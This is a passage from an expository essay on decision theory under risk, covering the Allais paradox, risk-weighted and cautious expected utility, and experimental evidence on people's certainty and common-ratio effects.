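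This is a good answer to the charge that redescription is a trick, but it only partly answers Tversky. If we know that someone cares only about money, we can still say that choosing both A and D fails to serve that goal. But we could never learn this from the choices alone. Without independent knowledge of the agent's goals, the theory predicts nothing. This limitation also matters for predictions about AI agents.

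The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a possible compromise: choose the description that best balances fit against simplicity across all of an agent's preferences. A dread of regret might belong in that description because it could also explain how the person buys insurance or chooses a job, whereas Herb's feelings about Fiat explain only his choices between three shares.

### Prizes that nobody can win

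Finer outcomes also cause a mathematical problem, even for those who accept Schwarz's view. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem requires the agent to rank impossible lotteries too, such as a 50% chance of "a million, held as a certainty". The disappointed agent faced the same problem. Offering a 50% chance of receiving option A doesn't help, because the theory treats that as equal to a 50% chance of a million, which is no longer certain.

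We can still find a gamble that the agent considers exactly as good as the sure million, and use it to assign a utility to "a million, held as a certainty". But that utility applies only at probability 1, and a million won in a gamble has a different one. This is the same as the two-function model of the certainty bonus, with v(x) as the utility of "x, held as a certainty".

The LessWrong essay *VNM expected utility theory* raises the same problem with a family version of the kidney case. A mother is indifferent between giving a car to her son and to her daughter, but would rather toss a coin for it, a preference that violates independence. The most natural repair is to give the toss its own prizes, "the son gets the car by a toss" and "the daughter gets the car by a toss", which are slightly better than plain gifts. Broome's principle allows this if fairness is a reason to prefer the toss.

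The theorem now requires the parent to rank "the son gets the car by a fair toss" as a sure prospect, but a toss that the son is certain to win isn't fair. Suppose a plain gift to either child is worth 1 and the coin toss is worth 1.1. We could assign 1.1 to each of the new prizes, or 1.3 to the son's and 0.9 to the daughter's. Both assignments average 1.1, and the parent can't have a chance of one prize without an equal chance of the other, so her choices can't reveal which child she hopes will win.

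The essay avoids adding new prizes by suggesting that indifference in the theory means only the lack of a strong preference. The parent may then favour the toss as long as it has no downside, but not if it brings a 2% chance that neither child gets the car. This is a sensible way to treat a tie-breaker, but it doesn't help with the Allais pattern, in which people give up a higher expected utility for certainty.

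Savage's theory has the same difficulty in a more general form. It requires preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, which Broome calls the rectangular field assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone buying drinks for the weekend. Lemonade is better on a hot day, so Savage's axioms are plausible only if the descriptions of outcomes include the weather. But then the agent must have preferences about an act that yields "lemonade in hot weather" when it is cold. Adding more detail to make the axioms reasonable also adds to the impossible acts the agent has to rank.

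Dreier considers this less serious than it looks. Gustafsson's principle can sometimes remove the impossibility by replacing a comparison with the feature of it that one may rationally care about. Maurice can't choose between mountaineering and "home, when the only alternative is Rome", but he could choose between mountaineering and "home, without being a coward". Perhaps "a million, with peace of mind" could also be a lottery prize, if the organisers held the draw in secret and gave the winners a sedative before announcing the result. But no such arrangement could give someone a 50% chance of winning certainty itself.

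Other theorems assume less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* report that Richard Bradley obtained a result like Savage's without the rectangular field assumption, by adding structure to the options. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu needed only two acts that each give the same outcome in every state.

### Jeffrey's alternative

Richard Jeffrey's theory, which Bradley and Stefánsson extended to cover what might have happened, avoids impossible lotteries altogether. It has no separate lists of acts, states and outcomes. The agent ranks propositions, such as "it will rain" or "I toss a coin for the car", according to how desirable it would be for them to be true. If p and q can't both be true, the desirability V of "p or q" is

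V(p or q) = [P(p)·V(p) + P(q)·V(q)] / [P(p) + P(q)],

where P is the agent's degree of belief.

In the parent's case, let p be "we toss a coin and the son wins" and q be "we toss a coin and the daughter wins". She can't choose to make p true, but she can consider how much she would welcome the news that it is. If p and q each have a desirability of 1.1, so does the toss. She never has to consider a fair toss that the son is certain to win, because the ranking includes only propositions that she thinks possible. Someone who values certainty can likewise rank "I receive a million as a certainty" without imagining it as a prize in a lottery.

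The theory has an axiom called averaging instead of independence. If p and q can't both be true, "p or q" cannot rank above both or below both. This doesn't prevent the parent from preferring the toss to both plain gifts, since "we toss a coin" is a different proposition from "we simply give the car to one of them". It also doesn't directly conflict with the Allais pattern.

In 1966 the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved a representation theorem for the theory, so it is often called Bolker-Jeffrey. The theorem has strong assumptions of its own. Every proposition must divide into more specific ones, for example by adding the result of another coin toss, and the agent may not give any ranked proposition a probability of zero. Another axiom, impartiality, makes it possible to recover probabilities from preferences. Jeffrey admitted that "the axiom is there because we need it". Mongin and Baccelli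 (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, argue that these conditions make the theorem hard to apply, and that excluding zero probabilities is a real handicap in game theory.

The main cost, however, is that preferences no longer determine the agent's utilities and beliefs as tightly as in the older theories. Suppose an agent is waiting for news that will be either good or bad, and that a proposition certain to be true has a desirability of 0. Here are two descriptions of the agent:

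| | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, first description | 40% | 60% |
| Desirability, first description | 3 | −2 |
| Probability, second description | 70% | 30% |
| Desirability, second description | 1.71 | −4 |

The second description comes from multiplying each probability in the first by 1 + V/4, where V is the original desirability, and dividing the desirability by the same number. The average is 0 in both cases, since 0.4 · 3 = 0.6 · 2 and 0.7 · 1.71 ≈ 0.3 · 4. As long as no proposition starts with a desirability of −4 or less, the same conversion works for all of them and leaves their ranking unchanged. So the agent's preferences don't show whether it considers good news more likely than bad, or even whether the good news would be a bigger gain than the bad news would be a loss. A claim such as "peace of mind is worth a twentieth as much as a million" would be equally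 uncertain.

Bolker showed that the usual uniqueness returns if desirability has no upper or lower bound, but Mongin and Baccelli find this restriction artificial. The philosopher James Joyce proposed another remedy, which is to take some facts about the agent's beliefs as given, alongside its preferences. Mongin and Baccelli object that this abandons the tradition of deriving beliefs from preferences alone. That objection matters less for Allais's problem, where the chances are stated, and von Neumann and Morgenstern also took the probabilities as given. If the agent believes the stated chances, at most one of the two descriptions can be right.

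## Can certainty be weighed in the decision rule instead of the outcomes?

A person who chooses A and D may care only about money, not regret, fairness or peace of mind, and still think that the worst result should get more weight than its probability when she compares her options. In 1982 the economist John Quiggin worked out a rule of this kind, now called rank-dependent utility, to describe how people choose. In her book *Risk and Rationality*, Lara Buchak uses the same formula as a standard of rational choice, which she calls risk-weighted expected utility.

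### Starting from the worst outcome

The agent starts with the utility of an option's worst outcome, since it is certain to get at least that. It then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. With outcomes x₁ to xₙ ordered from worst to best, and Pᵢ for the probability of getting xᵢ or better,

value = u(x₁) + r(P₂)·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)·[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

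The function r rises without jumps from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², unlikely improvements lose most of their weight, so the agent avoids risk.

Let the utilities be 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million. Expected utility then favours B over A, by 1.09 to 1, and D over C, by 0.20 to 0.11. With squared chances, the values are:

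- A: 1
- B: 0.99² · 1 + 0.10² · 1 = 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901
- C: 0.11² · 1 = 0.0121
- D: 0.10² · 2 = 0.02

The agent chooses A and D, and would do so as long as the utility of $5 million is between 1.21 and 2.99. Raising a chance from 99% to 100% adds 0.0199 to its weight, while raising it from 10% to 11% adds 0.0021.

But raising the chance from 98% to 99% adds 0.0197, almost as much as the final step. This agent values security all along the scale, not just at certainty. The rule therefore also covers Morlat's guillotine, where no option was certain. In his first pair, the riskier option lowers the chance of survival from 99% to 98%, a loss of 0.0197 times the value of staying alive. In the second pair, it lowers the chance from 51% to 50%, a loss of only 0.0101 times that value. Someone for whom the chance of a million francs is worth an amount between those two losses will choose as Morlat's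 men did.

The rule never leads an agent to prefer a sure sum to a gamble that cannot pay less. It values a coin toss between $1 million and $1.1 million by starting from the worst outcome, $1 million, and adding value for the chance of an extra $100,000, so the toss is worth more than a sure million. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, explains why this holds in general by rewriting the formula as a weighted average. The weight of an outcome is r of the chance of doing at least that well, minus r of the chance of doing better. In B, the weights are 0.0199 for nothing, 0.9701 for $1 million and 0.01 for $5 million. Because r always rises with probability, every weight is positive, so improving any prize improves the lottery, as stochastic dominance requires.

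It matters that r applies to the chance of doing *at least* so well. If an agent instead squared the probability of each prize separately, each side of the coin toss would have a weight of a quarter. With utility proportional to money, the toss would then be worth only $525,000, so the agent would take a sure $600,000 over it even though the toss pays at least $1 million.

### A third attitude

Expected utility theory explains a choice by two attitudes: how much the agent values each outcome and how likely it thinks each one is. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak adds a third: how much weight the agent gives to what happens in the worse states compared with the better ones.

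This attitude lets us separate the two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup to a coin toss between two cups and none. The one who would enjoy the second cup as much as the first can have utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for no cups, one cup and two cups. With squared chances, the toss is worth only 0.25 · 2 = 0.5, less than the single cup. Ahmed's *Risk and Rationality*, a review of Buchak's book, gives a similar example with money. Someone who values every dollar equally, and squares the chances, is offered a coin toss to win or lose $1. The toss is worth −1 + 0.25 · 2 = −0.5, so this person would pay up to 50 cents to avoid it. Cutting the loss by about 67 cents would make the toss acceptable, but the prize would have to rise by $2 to have the same effect.

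Buchak defends this extra attitude as rational by treating decision theory as an account of choosing means to ends. On her view, a chance of a better outcome must always count in favour of an option, since otherwise the agent would not be pursuing its ends. But pursuing ends doesn't settle how a gain in one state trades off against a loss in another, so two people with the same goals and beliefs may still disagree about whether to secure a decent result or try for an excellent one. In *Risk and Tradeoffs* (2014), she argues that expected utility theory restricts attitudes to risk so severely because it leaves out these trade-offs, which are part of instrumental rationality.

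Buchak proved that preferences satisfying her axioms determine the agent's probabilities and its function r exactly, and its utilities up to the choice of zero and unit. The third attitude is therefore more than an extra parameter for fitting awkward choices. Each attitude affects behaviour differently. If an agent would rather bet on one event than another, it considers that event more likely. Its attitude to risk shows in how much compensation it demands elsewhere in a gamble for a worse result in a given event.

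Such an agent still follows the sure-thing principle among options that rank the states in the same order. The Allais options do not all rank them in the same order. In the urn table, balls 12 to 100 pay more than ball 1 in B but less than ball 1 in C.

One drawback is that complicated decisions become harder to break into parts. The philosopher Rachael Briggs imagines someone deciding whether to buy a frozen yogurt that may be cursed and may come with a free topping. An expected utility maximiser can work out an average for the cursed cases and another for the rest, then combine them. Buchak replies that her agent can also consider those two groups separately, because every cursed result is worse than every uncursed one. She concedes that the agent can't do the same with "topping" and "no topping", because both groups include cursed and uncursed results.

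### How much weight can the worst outcome have?

Squaring is only one possible choice of r. Easwaran extends the theory to functions that go to infinity as p approaches 1, such as r(p) = −ln(1 − p). An agent with this function gives priority to the worst outcome. It chooses A over B, and would do so even if B's chance of paying nothing were one in a billion. C and D, however, have the same worst outcome, so the agent compares their other outcomes. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2, D has a value of 0.21 and C has 0.12, so the agent chooses D.

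Easwaran's rule nearly describes Allais's prudent person and, unlike the certainty bonus, respects stochastic dominance. But it gives up continuity, because no prize can make up for even a tiny chance of getting nothing. Someone who followed it could not cross the road for a $10 note if staying put were perfectly safe. Buchak's original theory keeps r finite, so the agent will always give up its guarantee for a large enough prize.

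### Is the attitude to risk hidden in the outcomes?

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew thinks expected utility theory can accommodate all these preferences by redescribing the outcomes. In a 2014 blog post, *Buchak on risk and rationality III*, he observes that Buchak's formula in effect multiplies three numbers for each prize: its probability, its utility and a factor that depends on its place in the lottery. Buchak multiplies the factor by the probability to get a weight, while Pettigrew multiplies it by the utility to get the utility of "this prize, from this lottery". The agent then averages these utilities using the ordinary probabilities, so it maximises expected utility.

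Here is the redescription of option B, with squared chances:

| | Nothing | $1 million | $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| Factor | 1.99 | 1.09 | 0.10 |
| Utility when received for sure | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Utility as a prize in B | 0 | 1.09 | 0.20 |

The average of the last row is 0.9901, as before. On Pettigrew's psychological reading of the factors, a cautious agent wants to have been sure of what it gets, so a top prize is worth less to it when winning took luck. He also argues that outcomes include how they came about. For example, a person may reasonably think a death is worse if they caused it, even if the victim would have died anyway.

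Buchak had raised the familiar worry that if we can redescribe outcomes freely, we can attribute almost any beliefs and desires to the agent. Pettigrew avoids this by deriving the utility of each redescribed outcome from the value of the same prize received for sure, using a single function r for all lotteries. Buchak accepts that this works and calls it ingenious.

Buchak replies that the richer utilities don't rank the outcomes in a way we could attribute to the agent. In the table, $5 million from B is worth less than $1 million from B. The ranking also depends on where we put the zero of the original scale, which is arbitrary. If we subtract 2 from the original utilities, making them −2, −1 and 0, the prizes in B have utilities of −3.98, −1.09 and 0, so $5 million is now the best, even though the agent's choices among lotteries haven't changed. Buchak concludes that Pettigrew's utility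 is a "muddle" of two attitudes that we understood better separately.

This is a good objection to Pettigrew's formula, but another formula avoids it. B has an expected utility of 1.09 and a risk-weighted value of 0.9901. Suppose we subtract the difference, about 0.10, from the utility of every prize in B. The prizes are then worth −0.10, 0.90 and 1.90. They stay in their natural order wherever we put the zero of the utility scale, and their probability-weighted average equals the risk-weighted value of 0.9901.

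Assigning less utility to a prize because it was won by chance makes sense for someone who would rather receive $5 million outright than win it in a draw. It misdescribes someone who doesn't care how the money arrived once it is in the bank. If two outcomes count as different only when the agent prefers one to the other, the second person's attitude to risk can't be part of the outcome, and Buchak's theory describes that person better.

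Another of Pettigrew's arguments applies to both people. He holds that the value an agent assigns to an option should be its estimate of the utility the option will bring. Suppose a bet on heads pays 100 units of utility if a fair coin lands heads, and a bet on tails pays 100 if it lands tails. An expected utility maximiser values each bet at 50, while a cautious agent that squares its chances values each at 25. If we measure the error of each estimate by squaring its distance from the utility the bet actually brings, the maximiser's errors add up to 5,000 and the cautious agent's to 6,250, however the coin lands. Exactly one of the bets will pay, so together they are certain to bring 100, but the cautious agent's estimates add up to 50.

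Buchak replies that these numbers are meant to rank the options as means to the agent's ends, not to serve as estimates. On her view, a cautious agent minds overestimating a bad result more than underestimating a good one. The reply seems right, since the agent can know that the two bets together yield 100, but it means giving up a natural way to understand what an option's value is.

### A draw that is worse than either prize

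Ahmed raises a more basic objection. Suppose you prefer lottery ticket X to lottery ticket Y, and you are offered two bets on a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the first bet gives you X and the second gives you Y. If it lands tails, both give you the same third thing. Buchak's theory permits you to prefer the second bet, though it seems obvious that you should prefer the first.

In the Allais options, the agent has a strange preference: it would rather have a sure million than a draw between a sure million and a lottery it likes more. Let G again be the lottery with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. With squared chances and utilities of 0, 1 and 2, G is worth (10/11)² · 2, or about 1.65, so the agent prefers it to a sure million, which is worth 1. Option B gives the agent G with probability 11% and a sure million with probability 89%, yet it is worth only 0.9901,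 less than either.

Buchak rejects the principle that makes this look irrational. She accepts a weaker one, which applies only if one option is at least as good as the other in every state. B does worse than A on ball 1, so it doesn't apply here. In her view, the value of a gamble depends on features of the whole, such as its worst case and the spread of its results, so a part of it has no fixed value that carries over to other gambles.

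Allais made much the same reply to Samuelson. It is consistent, but harder to accept here. The agent takes a 9% risk of getting nothing when it chooses G, so a simple wish to be sure of a fortune can't explain why it refuses a 1% risk in B. It refuses B because B's chance of $5 million is small, and squaring shrinks small chances the most.

In *Rational risk-aversion*, Williamson and Bottomley (2024) defend an axiom called betweenness, under which an agent that is indifferent between two options is also indifferent to a random draw between them. In its usual general form, the axiom also requires an agent that prefers one option to the other to rank the draw below the better option and above the worse one. Buchak's theory violates betweenness, and economists have shown that every rank-dependent rule does too, unless it reduces to expected utility. Williamson and Bottomley also object that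 expected utility and risk-weighted utility both make risk matter in the same way whether one gambles for loose change or for millions.

Their alternative gives a new philosophical defence to weighted utility, a theory that goes back to the economist Soo Hong Chew. In this theory, the extra weight w belongs to a prize, whatever its rank in the lottery:

value = [p₁·w(x₁)·u(x₁) + … + pₙ·w(xₙ)·u(xₙ)] / [p₁·w(x₁) + … + pₙ·w(xₙ)].

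Keep the utilities at 0, 1 and 2, and give "nothing" a weight of 11 and the other prizes a weight of 1. The two theories then give almost the same values for the Allais options, but not for G:

| Rule | A | B | C | D | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared chances | 1 | 0.990 | 0.012 | 0.020 | 1.653 |
| Weighted utility | 1 | 0.991 | 0.011 | 0.020 | 0.952 |

The weighted agent chooses A and D. It prefers the sure million to G, as Savage did with his smaller sums, and ranks B between them, as betweenness requires. If $5 million has a utility of only 1.2, any weight above 2 is enough for these choices, so a weight as extreme as 11 isn't needed. The agent can also give heavy weight to ruin and almost none to the loss of a few coins, so its caution can depend on the stakes.

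A drawback of weighted utility is that it does not guarantee stochastic dominance. If $5 million had a weight of 0.3, for example, a small chance of it would add less than the same chance of $1 million. The theorist has to restrict the weights to prevent this, whereas Buchak's theory respects dominance with any rising function r.

None of these arguments shows that caution itself is irrational. Stefánsson (2018) examines what he takes to be the strongest axiomatic argument that moderate risk aversion, such as turning down an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, is irrational. He finds that it depends on an assumption that anyone who thinks such risk aversion can be rational should doubt. Ahmed's principle has the same weakness when used against Buchak. Betweenness is a bigger problem for her, because Williamson and Bottomley share her view that expected utility theory forbids reasonable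 preferences.

### When in doubt, take the sure thing

All these rules make an agent cautious about low prizes or low chances, and favour sure prospects only as a by-product. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, start instead from the attraction of sure prospects. They replace independence with negative certainty independence, a weaker axiom that Dillenberger proposed in 2010. Under this axiom, certainty can make a prospect more appealing but never less. If an agent likes a lottery at least as much as a sure prospect, it must still do so after both are mixed in the same proportion with any third lottery. But an agent that prefers the sure prospect may switch to the lottery after mixing, because mixing removes the certainty.

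In Allais's problem, an agent that prefers G to a sure million must therefore choose B and D. An agent that prefers the sure million must choose A, but may choose either C or D. The axiom excludes only one combination of choices, B with C, which is the reverse of the Allais pattern. It also excludes the agent with squared chances, which prefers G to the sure million but still chooses A.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues proved that an agent satisfies this axiom, together with completeness, transitivity, continuity and a preference for more money over less, if and only if it values each lottery at the lowest certainty equivalent given by a set of utility functions. A lottery's certainty equivalent under a utility function is the sure sum whose utility equals the lottery's expected utility. For example, someone may feel that an even chance of $10,000 or nothing is worth between $3,500 and $4,500.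 If she is cautious, she will pay no more than $3,500 for it. A sure $3,000 is worth $3,000 under every function, so caution does not lower its value.

One of their examples uses the common ratio effect and just two utility functions, −e^(−0.0002x) and x^0.8. These are the certainty equivalents in dollars:

| Option | First function | Second function | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 for sure | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
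| 80% chance of $4,000 | 2,904 | 3,026 | 2,904 |
| 25% chance of $3,000 | 598 | 530 | 530 |
| 20% chance of $4,000 | 583 | 535 | 535 |

The agent takes the sure $3,000 in the first choice and the 20% chance of $4,000 in the second. With the first function alone, it would choose the $3,000 option both times, and with the second alone, the $4,000 option both times. The reversal occurs because a different function gives the lowest figure in each choice. Other choices of r can produce this reversal, but squaring the chances can't, because 0.20² is the same fraction of 0.25² as 0.80² is of 1.

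The cautious agent avoids the main faults of the two-function model of the certainty bonus. It respects stochastic dominance because every function in its set ranks more money above less, and its preferences never form a cycle because each lottery has a single value. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2024) later developed a successor model, Cautious Utility, which also captures the certainty effect.

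The theory also suggests that an agent could value certainty without fear or regret, because it knows what a sure sum is worth. Suppose the agent has not settled how to trade off risks, and is confident that one lottery is better than another only if all its utility functions agree. It still has to choose when they disagree. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that if it then always prefers a sure sum to a lottery it can't compare with that sum, the cautious rule is the only way to complete its preferences.

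This works neatly because the prizes are sums of money and the agent also measures value in money. An agent that isn't sure how to value a lottery may be just as unsure how to value a guaranteed holiday or, as Savage pointed out, what a guaranteed fortune will do for its life. The choice of measure matters even when the prizes are money. In a similar theory by the economist Fabio Maccheroni, the agent takes the lowest expected utility instead of the lowest certainty equivalent. Sure sums then have several possible values too, and the certainty effect disappears.

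The reason also depends on the agent being undecided about its values. If those values are settled enough to leave only one utility function in the set, the agent has no need for caution, and the rule becomes ordinary expected utility.

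## Do people and language models treat certainty as special?

A certainty bonus adds value only at 100%, while a rule that squares the chances also gives extra weight to the step from 98% to 99%. The two theories make the same predictions about the Allais choices but different ones when the safest option is only nearly certain, so experiments can distinguish between them. Experimenters also have to consider the possibility that people have ordinary preferences and sometimes choose the wrong option by mistake.

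### The classic problems

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave students and university staff imaginary choices. The amounts were in Israeli pounds, and 3,000 pounds was about a month's income for a typical family. Ninety-five people answered the first two questions below, and 66 answered the last two.

| Safer option | Riskier option | Share choosing the safer option |
|---|---|---|
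| 3,000 for sure | 80% chance of 4,000 | 80% |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 20% chance of 4,000 | 35% |
| 90% chance of 3,000 | 45% chance of 6,000 | 86% |
| 0.2% chance of 3,000 | 0.1% chance of 6,000 | 27% |

The second question divides both chances in the first by four, which should not change an expected utility maximiser's choice. Most people nevertheless switched to the gamble. This is called the common-ratio effect, and Kahneman and Tversky attributed it to the special appeal of certainty. They also tested the Allais pattern, called the common-consequence effect, with prizes of 2,400 and 2,500. Of 72 people, 82% took the sure 2,400, but 83% took the gamble when a 66% chance of 2,400 was removed from both options.

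The last two rows are harder to explain by certainty, because people switched there too, even though neither option was ever certain. *Temptation* (2024) distinguishes two possible reasons for switching when the chances shrink. A person may particularly like certainty, or may respond less and less to differences in risk. Kahneman and Tversky's own account, prospect theory, covers both pairs with a curve that gives too much weight to small chances and too little to large ones, and that rises fastest near 0% and 100%.

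### Moving the options away from certainty

We can look for a jump by shifting the Allais options slightly so that no outcome is certain. The reversal should disappear if it comes from a bonus at 100%, but most of it should remain if it comes from a smooth curve.

The economist John Conlisk tried this in 1989. People still violated independence, but no longer mainly in Allais's direction. In 1994 David Harless and Colin Camerer reanalysed 23 data sets and similarly found that expected utility theory described choices fairly well when both options in a pair could yield the same prizes, but badly when one option excluded a prize that the other allowed.

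Both results are evidence against a smooth curve, but they don't show a bonus for certainty. Option A guarantees a million and rules out winning nothing, and shifting the probabilities removes both attractions at once. Harless and Camerer's divide also separates pairs in which neither option is certain, so some of what they found may come from people's dislike of a new bad possibility.

In *Uncertainty Equivalents*, Andreoni and Sprenger (2011) studied how people value gambles as the gambles approach certainty in small steps. They offered 76 students at the University of California, San Diego, gambles that paid $10 with probability p and $30 otherwise. For each gamble, the students used a list to show what probability q of winning $30, and otherwise nothing, would be equally good. One randomly chosen decision determined each student's payment, and students earned $24.50 on average.

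If u($0) = 0, an expected utility maximiser will answer

q = 1 − p · [1 − u($10)/u($30)].

So q should fall in a straight line as p rises. Prospect theory predicts that q will fall faster and faster near the end. With a certainty bonus, q follows a straight line until the gamble becomes a sure $10, then jumps up. Disappointment theories predict a line that gradually flattens and may turn upwards. These were the average answers:

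| Chance of $10, otherwise $30 | 50% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good chance of $30 | 71.2% | 60.7% | 56.0% | 53.8% | 54.1% |

A straight line through the answers for chances up to 75% would reach about 48% at certainty, but the students valued a sure $10 more than that. On average, they even valued it slightly more than a gamble with a 95% chance of $10 and a 5% chance of $30, which always pays at least $10.

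The line flattens near the end, where prospect theory predicts it should steepen. But it starts to flatten at 90%, before anything is certain, which looks more like a gradual bend than a jump at certainty. Andreoni and Sprenger found a slight curve even below 75%, as disappointment theories predict, but preferred the certainty bonus as the simpler description. When the prizes were $30 and $50, or $10 and $50, the average answers kept falling all the way to certainty.

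The same students also stated what sure sum they would accept in place of various gambles. These answers produced the usual prospect-theory curve. An experimenter who measures every gamble against a sure sum may therefore conclude that people distort probabilities in general, when they actually have a liking for sure sums.

According to Andreoni and Sprenger, 29 of the 76 students violated stochastic dominance at least once when they compared certainty with 95%. Such violations occurred in 17.5% of these comparisons, against 4.3% of comparisons that did not involve certainty. The difference is less striking than it sounds, because the list moved in steps of five percentage points and the two answers should have differed by less than half a step, so marking one row too high was enough to create a violation. Many of the other comparisons involved gambles so far apart that a small slip could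 not reverse them. Still, students who violated dominance more often also tended to accept lower sure sums for gambles with a high chance of winning. The correlations were modest, at 0.21 to 0.25 in size, but random slips on one task would not explain them.

### How much of the reversal is noise?

Random errors can produce a common-ratio effect in people whose preferences satisfy independence. Dividing all the chances by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so the options become harder to tell apart and errors become more common.

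Imagine 100 expected utility maximisers, of whom 60 slightly prefer a sure sum to a gamble and 40 strongly prefer the gamble. In the first choice, 5% of the 60 pick the wrong option and none of the 40 do, so 57 people take the sure sum. Now suppose the chances of winning shrink, and 34% of the 60 and 18% of the 40 pick the wrong option. Only 47 people then take the safer option, so the majority choice has changed even though nobody's preferences have.

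McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid this problem by asking 900 online participants for valuations instead of choices. A participant might state what prize would make a gamble as good as a sure sum, then answer again after the chances of winning each had been reduced by the same factor. If the errors average out to zero, the average difference between the two answers shows whether the underlying preference changed. McGranaghan and colleagues found no systematic common-ratio preference.

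Federico Echenique and Gerelt Tserenjigmid dispute this method in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*. If people make errors in judging utility and their utility functions curve, the resulting errors in dollars may not average out. They recommend checking instead whether the majority switches, so that more than half choose the sure option but fewer than half choose the safer option after the chances shrink. By this standard, 41% of the 143 designs in the survey cited earlier show the common-ratio effect and 7% show its opposite. In the 2024 data, each occurs in 10% of cases.

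Their test works well for repeated choices by one person, since someone who prefers the sure sum should choose it more than half the time despite symmetrical errors. It is less reliable for a group. In the example of the 100 people, the majority changes although nobody violates independence, and McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) note in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* that a mixture of people with different tastes can easily have this effect. So the 41% doesn't directly measure how many people violate the axiom.

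The lack of an average effect in 2024 isn't conclusive either. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated an agent that follows prospect theory in 3,645 different common-ratio problems, and it reversed its choice in only 383. In all 383, the sure sum was within 20% of the gamble's average payout. When one option is much better than the other, even an agent with a strong certainty effect chooses it both times.

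### Beyond the usual numbers

The choice of numbers matters a great deal. McGranaghan and colleagues combined two recent surveys by Pavlo Blavatskyy and others, which cover 143 experiments on the common-ratio effect and 81 on the common-consequence effect. About a third of the common-ratio experiments used Kahneman and Tversky's probabilities, and 42% of the common-consequence experiments used Allais's.

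| Experiments | Original probabilities | Other probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Common ratio | 30 points | 19 points |
| Common consequence | 17 points | −3 points |

Each figure is the percentage of participants who made the expected reversal minus the percentage who made the opposite one. With other probabilities, the common-ratio effect shrinks and the Allais pattern disappears, with a slightly negative figure.

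For their own experiment, McGranaghan and colleagues recruited 2,102 people online and used 20 combinations of probabilities. In three related choices, each participant stated the prize that would make two options equally good. The table shows one set of three choices and the answers that someone would give if they valued money in proportion to its amount but added a certainty bonus of $1 to a sure $27.

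| Safer option | Riskier option | Prize needed |
|---|---|---|
| $27 for sure | 90% chance of the prize | $31.11 |
| $27 for sure | 9% chance of the prize, 90% chance of $27 | $41.11 |
| 10% chance of $27 | 9% chance of the prize | $30.00 |

Without the bonus, all three answers would be $30. The bonus has its largest effect in the second row, where the gamble is nearly the same as the sure sum. Accepting that gamble means giving up the whole bonus for a 9% chance of a better prize.

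Across much of the range, the average participant did the opposite of what a certainty bonus predicts, asking for the smallest prize in the second kind of choice and the largest in the first. People were unusually willing to give up certainty when they could keep a high chance of the original sum and add a small chance of something better. McGranaghan and colleagues found that none of the leading alternatives they examined, including prospect theory and cautious expected utility, fits the full pattern. They suggest that people weigh the total chance of winning something, which is 99% in the second row, against the average value of what they might win.

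However, both traditional effects did appear near the probabilities used by Kahneman and Tversky and by Allais, even in the valuations, so they can't all be noise. People also differed widely. The most common combination of answers accounted for only 15% of observations, and about half of the variation came from lasting differences in preference.

Most experiments before Jain and Nielsen (2024) used a sure sum that the majority would prefer, which makes it easy to observe a switch towards risk but hard to observe a switch away from it. In *A Systematic Test of the Independence Axiom Near Certainty*, Jain and Nielsen compared a sure $20 with 45 lotteries over $10, $20 and $30, spread evenly over the possible probabilities. They then mixed both options with a sure $10 in three proportions. In the main version, 118 students each made 68 choices.

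Under either a certainty bonus or cautious expected utility, people can switch only after choosing the sure $20. Students who chose the $20 switched in 15% of the mixed choices. But students who first chose the lottery switched to the safer option in 39%, and 81% of students committed more violations of this second kind than of the first. The difference remained when Jain and Nielsen compared questions with similar-sized majorities, so more frequent mistakes among the risky choices don't fully explain it.

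They also replaced the sure $20 with a lottery that paid $20 with probability 90%, and $10 or $30 with probability 5% each. The share of violations fell only from 25% to 22%, and violations remained over three times as common after a risky choice. If certainty itself had caused most of the violations, removing it should have reduced them more.

This experiment shares a weakness with many others. The students were paid for only one of their 68 choices, drawn at random, so the "sure" $20 was itself a prize in a larger lottery. Jain and Nielsen acknowledge this, but cite earlier work in which paying for a single choice gave similar results. The stakes were also small, and someone who takes risks for $10 may still want a guarantee when a million dollars is at stake.

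The evidence best supports the limited conclusion that some people put extra value on certainty, especially when they would have to give up a guaranteed good outcome for a chance at a modestly better prize. Wider tests support neither a jump at 100% nor the usual smooth curve as a general description of how people choose.

### Do people want to correct their choices?

Even if everyone consistently showed the certainty effect, it could still be irrational, since people can share a mistake. It would be more informative to know whether people stand by their choices after noticing that those choices conflict with a principle they accept.

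In 2022 Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck asked people which rules they wanted their choices to follow, then pointed out the choices that broke those rules. Participants chose 85% of the standard axioms and 10% of a set of opposite rules. Many changed their conflicting choices to fit the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck concluded that a large share of violations are mistakes.

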